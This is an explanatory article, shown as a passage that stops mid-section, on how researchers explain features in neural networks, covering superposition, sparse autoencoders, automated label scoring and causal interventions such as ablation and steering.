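# Contrastive and Causal Explanation of Neural Network Features: What Counts as Explaining a Learned Representation

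## What a feature is and what can be asked about it

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds the numbers it receives and passes the results on. During training, an algorithm adjusts the multipliers, called weights, over many examples until the outputs are good. Engineers choose the examples and the measure of a good output, but not what the numbers inside the network stand for, and training produces no record of this. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work it out by studying the internal computations of trained networks.

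Interpretability research usually studies features, which are roughly pieces of a network's internal representation that researchers can single out and try to explain. One example is a pattern of activity that appears when an image contains a dog. Researchers might explain a feature by describing the inputs that activate it, measuring its effect on the output, or identifying its role in an algorithm the network carries out. They might also use it to explain why the network gave one answer rather than another, or try to state what it represents. All of these are called interpretation, but success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

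### Activations, neurons and directions

For each input, a layer computes a list of numbers called its activation. Researchers treat this list as a vector, so a layer with 512 numbers gives each input a position in a 512-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to one number in the list and one axis of the space. A direction can point anywhere in the space and usually combines many neurons. If a layer has two neurons with values 3 and 4, the activation's value along a direction that weights them 0.6 and 0.8 is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.

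Most work on features assumes that they are directions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) points to a well-known result about word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model: the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", gives roughly the vector for "queen", as if one direction carried gender. In a linear representation, every feature has its own direction, and the activation is the sum of those directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. The strengths can depend on the input in complicated ways, but the activation must be a linear function of the strengths. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, treats the assumption as a useful approximation. Researchers have changed models' behaviour by pushing activations along single directions, but they have also found representations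 that no single direction captures.

Whether single neurons are worth studying depends on the layer. Some layers apply a function to each number separately, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This distinguishes the axes from other directions. In other parts of the model, nothing distinguishes them. Elhage and colleagues note that one could apply an invertible linear map to a word embedding, undo the map in the weights that follow, and get a model with the same outputs but entirely different axes.

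### Superposition

Even where the axes are special, many neurons are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) cites a neuron in the image classifier Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. It also reports finding a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic.

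The leading explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. An n-dimensional space has at most n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions to store features, but reading one feature then also picks up a little of the others. This interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then seldom occur together.

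Elhage and colleagues showed this by training a small network to compress five artificial features of unequal importance into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were dense, the trained network represented only the two most important ones, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

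Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a still smaller example, in which two on-off features are stored in the single number h = f₁ − f₂. A value of 1 means that only the first feature is present, −1 means only the second, and 0 means neither or both. A ReLU decoder makes errors only when both are present. If each feature occurs independently with probability p, this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% when p is 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers half of the variance, however rare the features are. A linear test can therefore do badly on a feature that the network stores almost perfectly.

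Neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several features, without superposition. If two features lie at right angles, one on each neuron, and the pair is rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, but their directions still do not overlap and no information is lost. Shi and colleagues therefore define features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single decoder can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy. Bricken and colleagues describe another way that polysemantic neurons can arise without superposition. With one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive features that each require a different prediction, a neuron that fires for two features achieves a lower loss (about 0.7) than one that fires for a single feature (about 0.8). Barez and colleagues conclude that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models.

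### Sparse autoencoders

If features are overlapping directions, researchers have to estimate those directions from the activations. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first out of a large set of learned units called latents. For an activation x, the encoder computes a strength for every latent i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

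Here eᵢ holds the encoder's weights for the latent, b is an offset common to all latents, and cᵢ is an offset for this one. The product eᵢ · (x − b) measures how far the activation points the latent's way. The ReLU then sets the strength to exactly zero unless the total is positive, so a negative cᵢ works as a threshold. The decoder adds up one direction dᵢ per latent, in proportion to the strengths:

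x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

When researchers say that an SAE has found a feature, they usually mean one of these directions together with the strengths that go with it. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over many activations:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …)

The first term is the squared error, which keeps the rebuilt activation close to the original. The second, the L1 penalty, grows with the total strength of the latents and so drives most of them to zero on any given input. The number λ sets the penalty's weight. Without the penalty, an SAE with more latents than dimensions could copy its input perfectly using directions of no interest.

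Penalizing the number of active latents would be more direct, but Barez and colleagues explain that the slope of this count is zero almost everywhere, so the training algorithm can't use it to tell which changes would reduce the count. They also explain that designers usually fix the length of every dᵢ at one because training could otherwise halve every strength and double the length of every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction or making anything sparser. The L1 penalty also shrinks the strengths of latents that ought to be active. Some newer designs avoid this by keeping only the k largest strengths (Top-k) or by learning a separate threshold for each latent (JumpReLU).

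Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 latents on a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer language model, using 8 billion data points. The loss has no term for the model's output, so a latent's effects on the output are a useful independent check. The loss also has no term for human concepts, so each learned latent is just an index and some numbers, without a name. Another training run may produce a different set of latents.

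People, or other models, name the features afterwards. Bricken and colleagues called latent A/1/3450 an Arabic-script feature because Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens (the fragments of text that a language model processes) but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. Setting the latent to zero during a run, a form of ablation, made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. The fit is imperfect, because the latent stayed off for several instances of the Arabic prefix "al-", where a different latent was active. The case was also favourable, since a computer can recognise Arabic characters mechanically. The researchers say that they picked such features for ease of analysis, and that there would be no such simple test for text about fantasy games, for instance.

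Identifying a feature is different from saying what it encodes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) calls the first designation and the second semantic interpretation, and notes that researchers could locate a property, measure it and intervene on it reliably without having any human concept for it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) likewise uses "feature" for a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and treats its relation to human concepts as a question to investigate.

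### Vehicle and content

Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) observe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers sometimes use "feature" for a component of a model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes for a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers of mind separate the two by calling the internal thing that does the representing the "vehicle" and what it represents the "content". For example, the blue line on a map is a vehicle whose content is the river.

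Iwan Williams (2024), in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, points out that influential papers switch between using "feature" for something inside a network and for something in its input. Olah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on image classifiers, wrote that "features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. In the same paper, they deny that a neuron responding to both cats and cars has found a "subtle shared feature", which would have to be something in the pictures. Elhage and colleagues count both the colour red and curve detectors as features.

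Switching between the two senses of "feature" matters because they belong to different research questions. One question is which contents a model represents, for example whether it represents dogs or merely fluffy things. Another is which vehicles carry a known content, and whether they are neurons or directions.

Even with the two senses separated, "feature" has several technical meanings. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) list four uses within mechanistic interpretability and contrast them with one from causal representation learning, a neighbouring field in which researchers try to recover the hidden factors that generated a dataset. The table adds definitions from other works.

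| What "feature" refers to | Where the usage appears | Inside the network? |
|---|---|---|
| A single neuron | Early work on image classifiers | Yes |
| A direction in activation space | Work on linear representations and steering | Yes |
| A latent of an SAE | The dominant current usage, according to Joshi and colleagues | Yes |
| A node in a circuit, the part of a network responsible for some behaviour | Circuit analysis | Yes |
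| Any subspace of the representation, meaningful or not | The definition Joshi and colleagues adopt | Yes |
| A geometric structure that predicts a concept and causally affects its expression | Barez and colleagues | Yes, with a concept attached |
| A property of the input for which a large enough network would reliably reserve a neuron | Elhage and colleagues | No |
| A true factor behind the data | Causal representation learning | No |

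Elhage and colleagues chose their definition after ruling out alternatives. "Any function of the input" was too broad, and "any property humans understand" would exclude properties a network discovers before people do. They concede that their own definition is slightly circular. Published definitions disagree about an SAE latent that tracks some property of the text but has no effect on anything the model does. Joshi and colleagues would still count its direction as a feature, because they treat its meaning as a separate empirical question, while the definition from Barez and colleagues excludes it. It is safest to use "feature" for the unit inside the network, usually a direction, without assuming what it represents or what effects it has.

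### Five questions about one feature

A hypothetical example shows how many things there are to find out about such a unit. An image classifier scores every picture for several possible answers, including "retriever", "spaniel" and "cat". Researchers have isolated a feature inside it, a direction that has no name yet. They run 1,000 images through the classifier and record when the feature fires, meaning that its strength is above zero.

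| Images | Number tested | Feature fires on |
|---|---|---|
| Dogs on grass | 100 | 95 |
| Dogs indoors | 100 | 10 |
| Cats on grass | 100 | 5 |
| Others, none showing a dog | 700 | 0 |

Then they steer the model by adding one unit of the feature to its activations. The "retriever" score rises by 2.0 and the "spaniel" score by 1.9, while the "cat" score does not change.

One question about the feature is what activates it. The answer is a description of images, and the table gives direct evidence for it. "Dog on grass" describes 95 of the 110 images that activate the feature, and only 5 images of dogs on grass fail to activate it. "Dog" describes 105 of the 110, but 95 of the 200 dog images do not activate it.

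The steering result is the relevant evidence for what the feature causes. Increasing the feature raises the scores for two breeds of dog and does not change the scores for cats. Someone who had seen only these scores would have no reason to mention grass when describing the feature, though someone who had seen only the table probably would.

We can also ask what step the feature carries out. Perhaps the classifier computes whether the picture shows a dog, computes separately whether the scene is outdoors, and combines the two results to choose a breed. The feature might then hold the first result, rather unreliably, or it might hold the combination. Neither experiment shows which, because a claim about a step also covers what earlier parts of the network supply and what later parts do with the result. Shi and colleagues sort such claims into six levels. The lowest is that an activation carries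 some information about a feature, and the highest is that an account in terms of features correctly predicts what would happen in cases it was not fitted to. They stress that evidence for one level need not settle another.

How much a feature explains an output depends on the alternative, even when the picture, the output and the feature stay the same. Suppose the classifier answers "retriever". The feature is a large part of why it did not answer "cat", since each unit of activation widens the gap between the two scores by 2.0. The feature hardly explains why it did not answer "spaniel", because each unit widens that gap by only 0.1. We can also ask why the feature fired on this picture, compared with a picture of a dog on a sofa or a cat on the same lawn.

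We can also ask what the feature represents. It could be dogs, dogs on grass, or the kinds of dog that people tend to photograph outdoors. This question differs from the others because its answer determines which of the feature's responses are errors. If the feature represents "dog on grass", its five firings for cats are errors, but if it represents "pet on grass", those firings are correct and the errors are the 95 cats on grass for which it stayed off. The table records only when the feature fired, so to identify mistakes, a researcher would first need to know what the feature is supposed to detect. A theory of content is meant to explain what determines this.

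## Explaining a feature by what activates it

We can describe what activates a feature without first settling what it represents. A feature is a function from inputs to activation strengths. On one view, we have explained the feature once we can say in words which inputs activate it strongly and which do not. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, take this to be the goal of most published labels.

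One of this view's advantages is that anyone can test a label's predictions on new inputs. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) read the label "years between 2000 and 2003" as a claim that the neuron fires on "2001", on any other phrase that names one of those years, and on nothing else. They can test this claim by running the neuron on new sentences and counting the errors. The test doesn't require a theory of meaning, since the label only has to sort inputs correctly, but someone must still decide what its words cover. Huang and colleagues, for example, had to decide whether "between" includes the end years.

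Labels are also cheap to produce, which matters because an SAE can have millions of latents. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that labelling 1.5 million features of the language model GPT-2 would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

### From top examples to a score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) introduced the usual procedure, using GPT-4 to label the neurons of the much smaller GPT-2 XL. The researchers first ran a large collection of text through GPT-2 XL and kept the excerpts on which each neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4 then read a neuron's top excerpts, with the activation at every token, and wrote a short label rather than choosing one from a fixed list. Finally, GPT-4 acted as a simulator. Given the label and some text, but not the activations, it predicted how strongly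 the neuron would fire at each token. The label's score is the correlation between predicted and true activations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relation.

Most neurons are inactive on most text, so a random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in *Automated Interpretability* that Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, computed on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts.

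The OpenAI team reported that over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, but that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that people wrote better ones than GPT-4. Some labels may have scored poorly because no short label fits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which the researchers adjusted directions in one layer until a label predicted their activations well. These directions averaged 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Some of that gap exists because the procedure chose the directions to raise the same score.

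Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) later applied the procedure to SAE latents in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They had a language model write a label for each latent from 40 excerpts of 32 tokens. Because a latent is inactive on nearly all text, they treated its label as a yes-or-no classifier and replaced the simulator with simpler tests. In "detection", a scoring model reads the label and several excerpts and picks out those that activate the latent. In "fuzzing", some tokens in each excerpt are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the label. A label that gives the right words but the wrong contexts can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, so it helps to run both.

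The procedure for image models is much the same. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes giving the labelling model the images that most activate the feature, sometimes with the inactive regions masked or a heatmap of its activity overlaid.

### Testing labels on new text

A handful of top examples usually fits several labels. *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model that tests its own guesses. The system reads ten top examples and proposes four hypotheses. For each one, it writes a sentence that ought to activate the latent and runs it through the target model to measure the latent's activation. It then accepts, rejects or revises the hypothesis, or tries a different sentence. Finally, it combines the accepted hypotheses. There may be several if the latent responds to more than one thing. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses activation feedback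 in a similar way for polysemantic neurons.

One latent in the model Qwen3-4B shows why the extra tests help. Neuronpedia, a public website of features with machine-written labels, described it as responding to English negative contractions ending in "n't". SAGE tested "won't" and "don't", found that neither activated the latent, and narrowed the label to "can't".

Han and colleagues compared SAGE with Neuronpedia on ten latents from each of four layers in three models. They measured generative accuracy, the share of sentences written from the label that activate the latent to more than half of its highest known strength. At layer 23 of GPT-OSS-20B, this was 0.12 for Neuronpedia and 0.67 for SAGE. They also used an older measure, the correlation between a simulator's predictions and the true activations on held-out text. In the same layer, this was 0.52 for Neuronpedia and 0.68 for SAGE.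 The improvement in correlation was much smaller in most other layers, and there was none in one layer.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to train the explainer. The explainer model receives a latent's direction, added to its own activations at a placeholder token, and at first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's labels. It then proposes several labels for each new latent. Another model writes texts to match each label, and the label's score is the latent's highest activation on any of those texts. Training teaches the explainer to prefer the best-scoring label to a plausible one that scored clearly lower. After two rounds, its labels had higher generative accuracy than those from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in all six layers tested. In one layer of Gemma-2-27B, its accuracy was 53.6%, compared with 44.4% for the better of the other two models.

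In one case, GPT-5 labelled a latent "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'", but text written from that label did not activate it. SAEExplainer's label described film titles containing the word "Hates", and text written from that label produced an activation of 12.44, about four times the highest value recorded on Neuronpedia. So the top examples from a collection of text may activate a feature much less strongly than other text could.

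Both systems correct labels that are too broad, but writing texts from a label is a poor way to catch labels that are too narrow. If that latent also fired on "hates" in recipes and love letters, texts about film titles would never reveal it, and the label would keep its high score. Oikarinen and colleagues found this bias towards narrow labels in evaluations that rely on generated inputs. The bias may partly explain why SAGE's gains were so much smaller on held-out text, which was not written from the label.

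### When the worse label scores higher

The invented image classifier shows the opposite bias. Its feature fired on 110 of the 1,000 images: 95 dogs on grass, 10 dogs indoors and 5 cats on grass. On the full set, "dog on grass" is a much better label than "dog". But suppose we test both labels on only those 110 images and 110 silent ones, drawn from the 700 that show no dogs and no cats on grass. "Dog" is right about 105 of the firing images and all of the silent ones, for a total of 215 out of 220. "Dog on grass" is wrong about the 10 dogs indoors and the 5 cats, so it scores 205.

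| Measure | "Dog" | "Dog on grass" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 220 test images | 215 | 205 |
| Correct on all 1,000 images | 900 | 980 |
| Recall: share of firing images that the label covers | 95% | 86% |
| Precision: share of images fitting the label on which the feature fires | 53% | 95% |
| F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall | 0.68 | 0.90 |

"Dog" wrongly predicts activity for 95 images of dogs, and the test contains none of them. If we had drawn the inactive images at random from all 890, about 12 would have shown dogs and the two labels would have scored almost the same. One image in five here shows a dog, but most concepts are far rarer in real data, so a random sample would seldom include the inputs that show a label is too broad. A better test would deliberately include matched negatives, such as images of dogs that don't activate the feature.

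Oikarinen and colleagues checked 18 measures of label quality for this kind of failure. They used neurons whose correct label they knew or could closely approximate, along with a list of the inputs that fit each label. In the missing-labels test, they removed a random half of the inputs from the list, as if the label were too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added random inputs until the list was twice as long, as if the label were too broad. A sound measure should give a lower score in both tests. They required the score to drop by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90% of neurons. The table gives the share of real neurons for which the score dropped, averaged over eight settings with image and language models.

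| Measure | Missing-labels test | Extra-labels test |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% |
| Balanced accuracy (firing and silent inputs count equally) | 98.7% | 53.7% |
| Correlation on top-and-random samples | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation on uniform samples | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| F1 | 93.7% | 99.8% |

Only five measures passed both tests, in these settings and on idealised neurons: correlation, F1, cosine similarity, intersection over union, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Recall passed the missing-labels test but failed the extra-labels test completely. Researchers measure recall when they show people a neuron's top images and ask whether the label fits. Random additions are a crude stand-in for a broad label, but real broader categories gave almost the same results.

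Most of the failures occur because features fire rarely. If a feature fires on one input in 10,000 and its label covers those inputs and as many others, accuracy falls by 0.0001, too little to notice, while precision falls from 1 to 0.5. Top-and-random sampling, which Bills and colleagues used with five excerpts of each kind, has the same weakness. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires only on "2000" but is labeled "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", five random excerpts will miss it about 99.5% of the time, and the label can get a perfect score.

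Huang and colleagues also audited 300 of the real labels that scored 0.8 or more. For each label, they wrote sentences that fitted it and searched a large collection of text for other text that made the neuron fire. Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these labels, the original score correlated at about −0.1 with F1, so it did not help identify which labels were accurate.

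Newer tests have problems too. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found that the software behind Neuronpedia's fuzzing tests put more marks on excerpts where a feature was silent than on excerpts where it fired. On 500 features of GPT-2, a rule that only counted the marks reached a balanced accuracy of 0.902, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.844. A score therefore means little unless we know what a rule that ignores the label would get on the same test. Chen found no sign that the language models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. The labels do carry information. On text without the marking cues, predictions from the real label had a correlation of 0.331 with the true activations, compared with 0.013 for predictions from other features' labels.

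### The same neuron on different datasets

Even a perfect measure assesses a label only on the data at hand. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how much the choice of data can matter by studying neuron 221 in the last layer of BERT, a language model from 2018. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that activated the neuron most were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase.

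The neuron was typical. Two annotators looked at sets of the ten sentences that most activated each of 25 neurons. Both found a pattern in 80% of these sets, compared with 14% of random sets. But across four datasets, each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average, and random directions showed patterns about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activations. Sentences from different datasets occupy separate regions of the space, and within each region similar sentences lie close together. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and so share a topic, whether or not the direction is related to it. The researchers advise testing every label on several datasets.

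One reply is to use more varied text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) uses the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and studies neurons that promote one particular next word, since these should behave more consistently. It concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text.

Other researchers object to relying on top examples at all. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) reports that a neuron's influence on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs, so a label for the strongest activations leaves out most of what the neuron does. It proposes labels that are weighted sums of concepts, such as "dog" and "pet", which can predict weak activations as well as strong ones. Sampling across the range of activation strengths is now common. *DECODE* (2026) divides a feature's activating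 examples into four bands by strength and takes five from each, and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) combines up to ten top examples with five from each band.

Wider sampling can make labels too broad to be useful. Paulo and colleagues found this problem in labels written from examples spread evenly over the activation range, while labels written from top examples were concise and specific but failed for weaker activations. Wider sampling also doesn't settle which text to use. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same features on two general collections of web text. The ten features with the best simulation scores on one collection overlapped with the ten best on the other less than chance would predict. Specialisation can hardly explain a difference between two such similar collections, though it would explain why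 a feature for computer code scored differently on Wikipedia. For one small model, the random choice of examples accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the design of the SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, so these results weaken claims about individual features more than claims about thousands of them.

### Features that respond to an absence

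Some features fire more strongly when a particular thing is missing from the input. In *What is Missing?*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026) say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron needs only a negative weight from a unit that detects the concept and a positive weight from something else that keeps the neuron active the rest of the time.

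Researchers trained a tiny network to detect whether an image contained a green pixel among red and blue ones. The output for "no green pixel" learned positive weights from red and blue and a negative weight from green. The image patches that activated this output most showed red and blue pixels, so anyone labelling it from those patches would have missed green, the only colour relevant to the task.

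They then looked for the same effect in three classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. For each neuron or channel in the last layer before the output, they took the 100 images that activated it most, pasted a small patch into a random corner of each and measured the activation again. The patch came from a random image, from one of the images that activated the unit most, or from one of those that activated it least. In VGG19, the average activation was 2.98 without a patch and 2.68 with a random patch, which suggests that pasting has little effect by itself. Patches from the least-activating images lowered it to 0.94. These patches also lowered the average from 0.18 to 0.03 in ResNet-50 and from −0.14 to −0.24 in a vision transformer, where random patches lowered it to −0.18.

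These units often seem to help distinguish between similar classes. One channel that mattered for recognising Border collies responded to features of that breed and was suppressed by features of the Leonberger, another large, long-haired dog. Hesse and colleagues base this interpretation on examples they inspected, and they have not traced the full computation.

Top examples miss such units because the images that activate a unit most contain as little as possible of whatever suppresses it. Those images also lack countless irrelevant things, so they don't show which absence matters. Sampling across the range of positive activations does not help much either, because suppression can push a unit below zero, and a ReLU then turns the result into the same zero that an irrelevant input gives. Hesse and colleagues recommend also looking at the inputs with the lowest values before the ReLU. A fuller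 label for the collie channel would then be "Border collie features, without Leonberger features".

Overlooking a model's reliance on an absence can do practical harm. The researchers trained a classifier on images of skin lesions in which every benign lesion came with a coloured patch. They applied a standard remedy, penalising the classifier for treating the patch as evidence of a benign lesion. When they added patches to malignant lesions, it still classified only 17% of them correctly, because it had learned to treat a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. Penalising that as well raised accuracy on these lesions to 43%.

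If the least-activating inputs are included, a label could in principle predict a feature's activation on any input, but it could still leave out what the rest of the network does with the feature. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. The neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might count sentences. In either case it would fire on exactly the same text and get the same label.

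## Explaining a feature by what it causes

On the causal view, we explain a feature by describing its effects on the rest of the network and on the output. For example, researchers could switch off OpenAI's full-stop neuron to find out what it does. If the model then failed to capitalise the next word, the neuron probably contributed to capitalisation. If the model still capitalised the word but no longer kept an accurate count of the sentences it had written, the neuron probably contributed to the count.

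### Explanation as answers to what-if questions

The causal view draws on interventionism, a theory of causation and explanation that the philosopher James Woodward developed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, interventionists hold that C causes E if and only if some possible intervention on C would change E or the probabilities of its values. An intervention is an experimental manipulation that affects E, if at all, only through C. A randomised trial is the standard example.

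We explain why a variable E has a certain value by citing a generalisation E = f(C) that holds under interventions, together with the actual value of C. Woodward (1997) requires an explanation to show both that the outcome was to be expected and how it would have changed under other conditions, thereby answering what he calls "what if things had been different" questions. This requirement excludes irrelevant facts. A man who takes birth control pills will not get pregnant, but the pills don't explain why, because he would not have got pregnant without them either.

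We can put the invented image classifier in this form. Each unit of its feature raised the "retriever" score by 2.0. Suppose that on one picture the score is 3.0 + 2.0f, where f is the strength of the feature. The feature has a strength of 3, so the score is 9.0. By the same equation, the score would have been 5.0 at a strength of 1 and 3.0 without the feature.

Such equations usually hold over a limited range. Hooke's law describes how a spring resists stretching, but only until the spring breaks. Steering has a similar limit, since a large enough push can wreck a model's output. Interventionists call a generalisation invariant under the interventions for which it still holds. We can use a generalisation to answer more what-if questions when it is invariant under a wider range of interventions.

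Some critics object that the theory will then always prefer the most detailed explanation, because low-level facts answer the most what-if questions. This objection is pressing for neural networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers already know every weight and can intervene anywhere with great precision, yet still don't understand the networks. With a complete list of weights, someone could calculate the answer to any what-if question about the output. An explanation in terms of features has to be both correct under interventions and short enough for a person to grasp.

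### Ablation, steering and patching

Three interventions do most of the work in interpretability. Let h be a layer's activation for an input x, d the feature's direction and f(x) its strength. Each intervention replaces the activation with

h′ = h + (m − f(x))d

where m is the strength the researcher wants, and then lets the rest of the network run. Ablation sets m to zero, which subtracts the feature's whole contribution. Steering adds a chosen amount α, so that m = f(x) + α. Activation patching takes m from a run on another input x′, so that m = f(x′). Researchers can also patch more than one feature at a time, up to the entire activation of a layer. Setting m to a fixed value, whatever the input, is known as clamping.

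Suppose that the classifier gives a picture the scores in the first row below, and that each added unit of its feature's strength has the same effect.

| Intervention | New activation | Strength | "Retriever" | "Spaniel" | "Cat" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | h | 3 | 9.0 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| Ablation | h − f(x)d | 0 | 3.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Steering with α = 1 | h + αd | 4 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 4.0 |
| Patching from a picture with strength 1 | h + (f(x′) − f(x))d | 1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 4.0 |

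Ablating the feature changes the answer to "cat", so the classifier needed it to classify this picture correctly. Steering doesn't change the answer, but it shows which scores the feature affects. Patching shows that a third of the feature's original strength would have been enough for the correct answer.

An intervention can mislead in several ways, such as by giving later layers activations unlike any they received in training. Ablating a neuron by setting it to zero can do this if the neuron rarely takes that value, but zero is a natural value for an SAE latent, which is inactive on most inputs.

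### Labels written from effects

"Dog on grass" was the better label for what activates the classifier's feature, but steering the feature only raised the scores for two breeds of dog, so "evidence for a dog" would be a better label for its effect. The two labels are compatible, since the first is needed to predict when the feature will fire and the second to steer the model. A fuller account would combine them: when the picture shows a dog on grass, the feature raises the scores of dog breeds.

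*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature in a language model that fires mainly on text about competition in business and finance. Amplifying it makes words about war more likely. Together, these facts suggest that the feature promotes the idea of war in business and social settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

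They tested two ways of writing labels from effects. A language model ends by computing a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It does this by rescaling the final activation and comparing it with a vector Uₜ for each token t. The first method, VocabProj, applies this last step directly to the feature's direction:

score(t) = Uₜ · Norm(d)

GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the 50 tokens with the highest scores and the 50 with the lowest. VocabProj needs one matrix multiplication and no text, but it skips all the layers between the feature and the output. TokenChange runs the model on 32 random passages with the feature clamped to a high value and averages the change in every token's logit. GPT-4o mini then writes a label from the tokens whose logits changed most.

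Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the label passed if the first group had the higher average activation. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model continued openings such as "I think", then did the same with two randomly chosen features. A judge model picked which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

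| Labels written from | Input test, neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct | Output test, SAE latents in Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 85.6% | 49.2% |
| VocabProj | 71.2% | 56.5% |
| TokenChange | 74.0% | 54.9% |

The latents in the table come from the residual stream, the running activation that each layer reads and adds to. Labels based on top examples usually did better on the input test, while labels based on effects usually did better on the output test. When GPT-4o mini was given both kinds of evidence, its labels for Gemma-2 improved on the best single method by 6% to 10% in both tests. The output results are still unimpressive, since more than two in five labels from the best single method failed a test with three options. The researchers also describe that test as fairly noisy.

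They then read the labels of 100 latents that had passed both tests. In 41% of cases, VocabProj and the top examples gave similar labels. In 23%, the VocabProj label was a more general version of the other, and in another 23% the two labels described different aspects that made sense together. The remaining 13% had no clear connection. What activates a feature therefore often matches what it promotes, but researchers can't assume that it does.

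Labels written from effects can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Researchers call a latent "dead" if nothing in their collection of text activates it, and in some SAEs for Gemma-2 up to 29% of latents were dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 of these and fed the model sentences written from their output labels, along with random combinations of the tokens the latents promoted or suppressed. This activated 62% of the dead latents in the residual stream but only 9.1% of those in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that process each token separately. Most of the revived latents responded to a prompt of only a start marker and a single token. These latents had seemed dead because of the text researchers used, much as BERT's neurons had seemed to mean different things on different datasets.

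Both methods describe a feature by the tokens it promotes or suppresses, which works poorly for some features. For example, a feature that tracks a token's position in the text may have effects that a list of tokens can't describe.

### Reading a feature's role from the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, look for those other effects. They represent an SAE feature by both its encoder weights eᵢ, which determine when it fires, and its decoder direction dᵢ, which it then adds to the residual stream. Comparing dᵢ with the output vectors Uₜ, as VocabProj does, estimates which tokens the feature promotes. Comparing eᵢ with the tokens' input embeddings estimates which tokens activate it.

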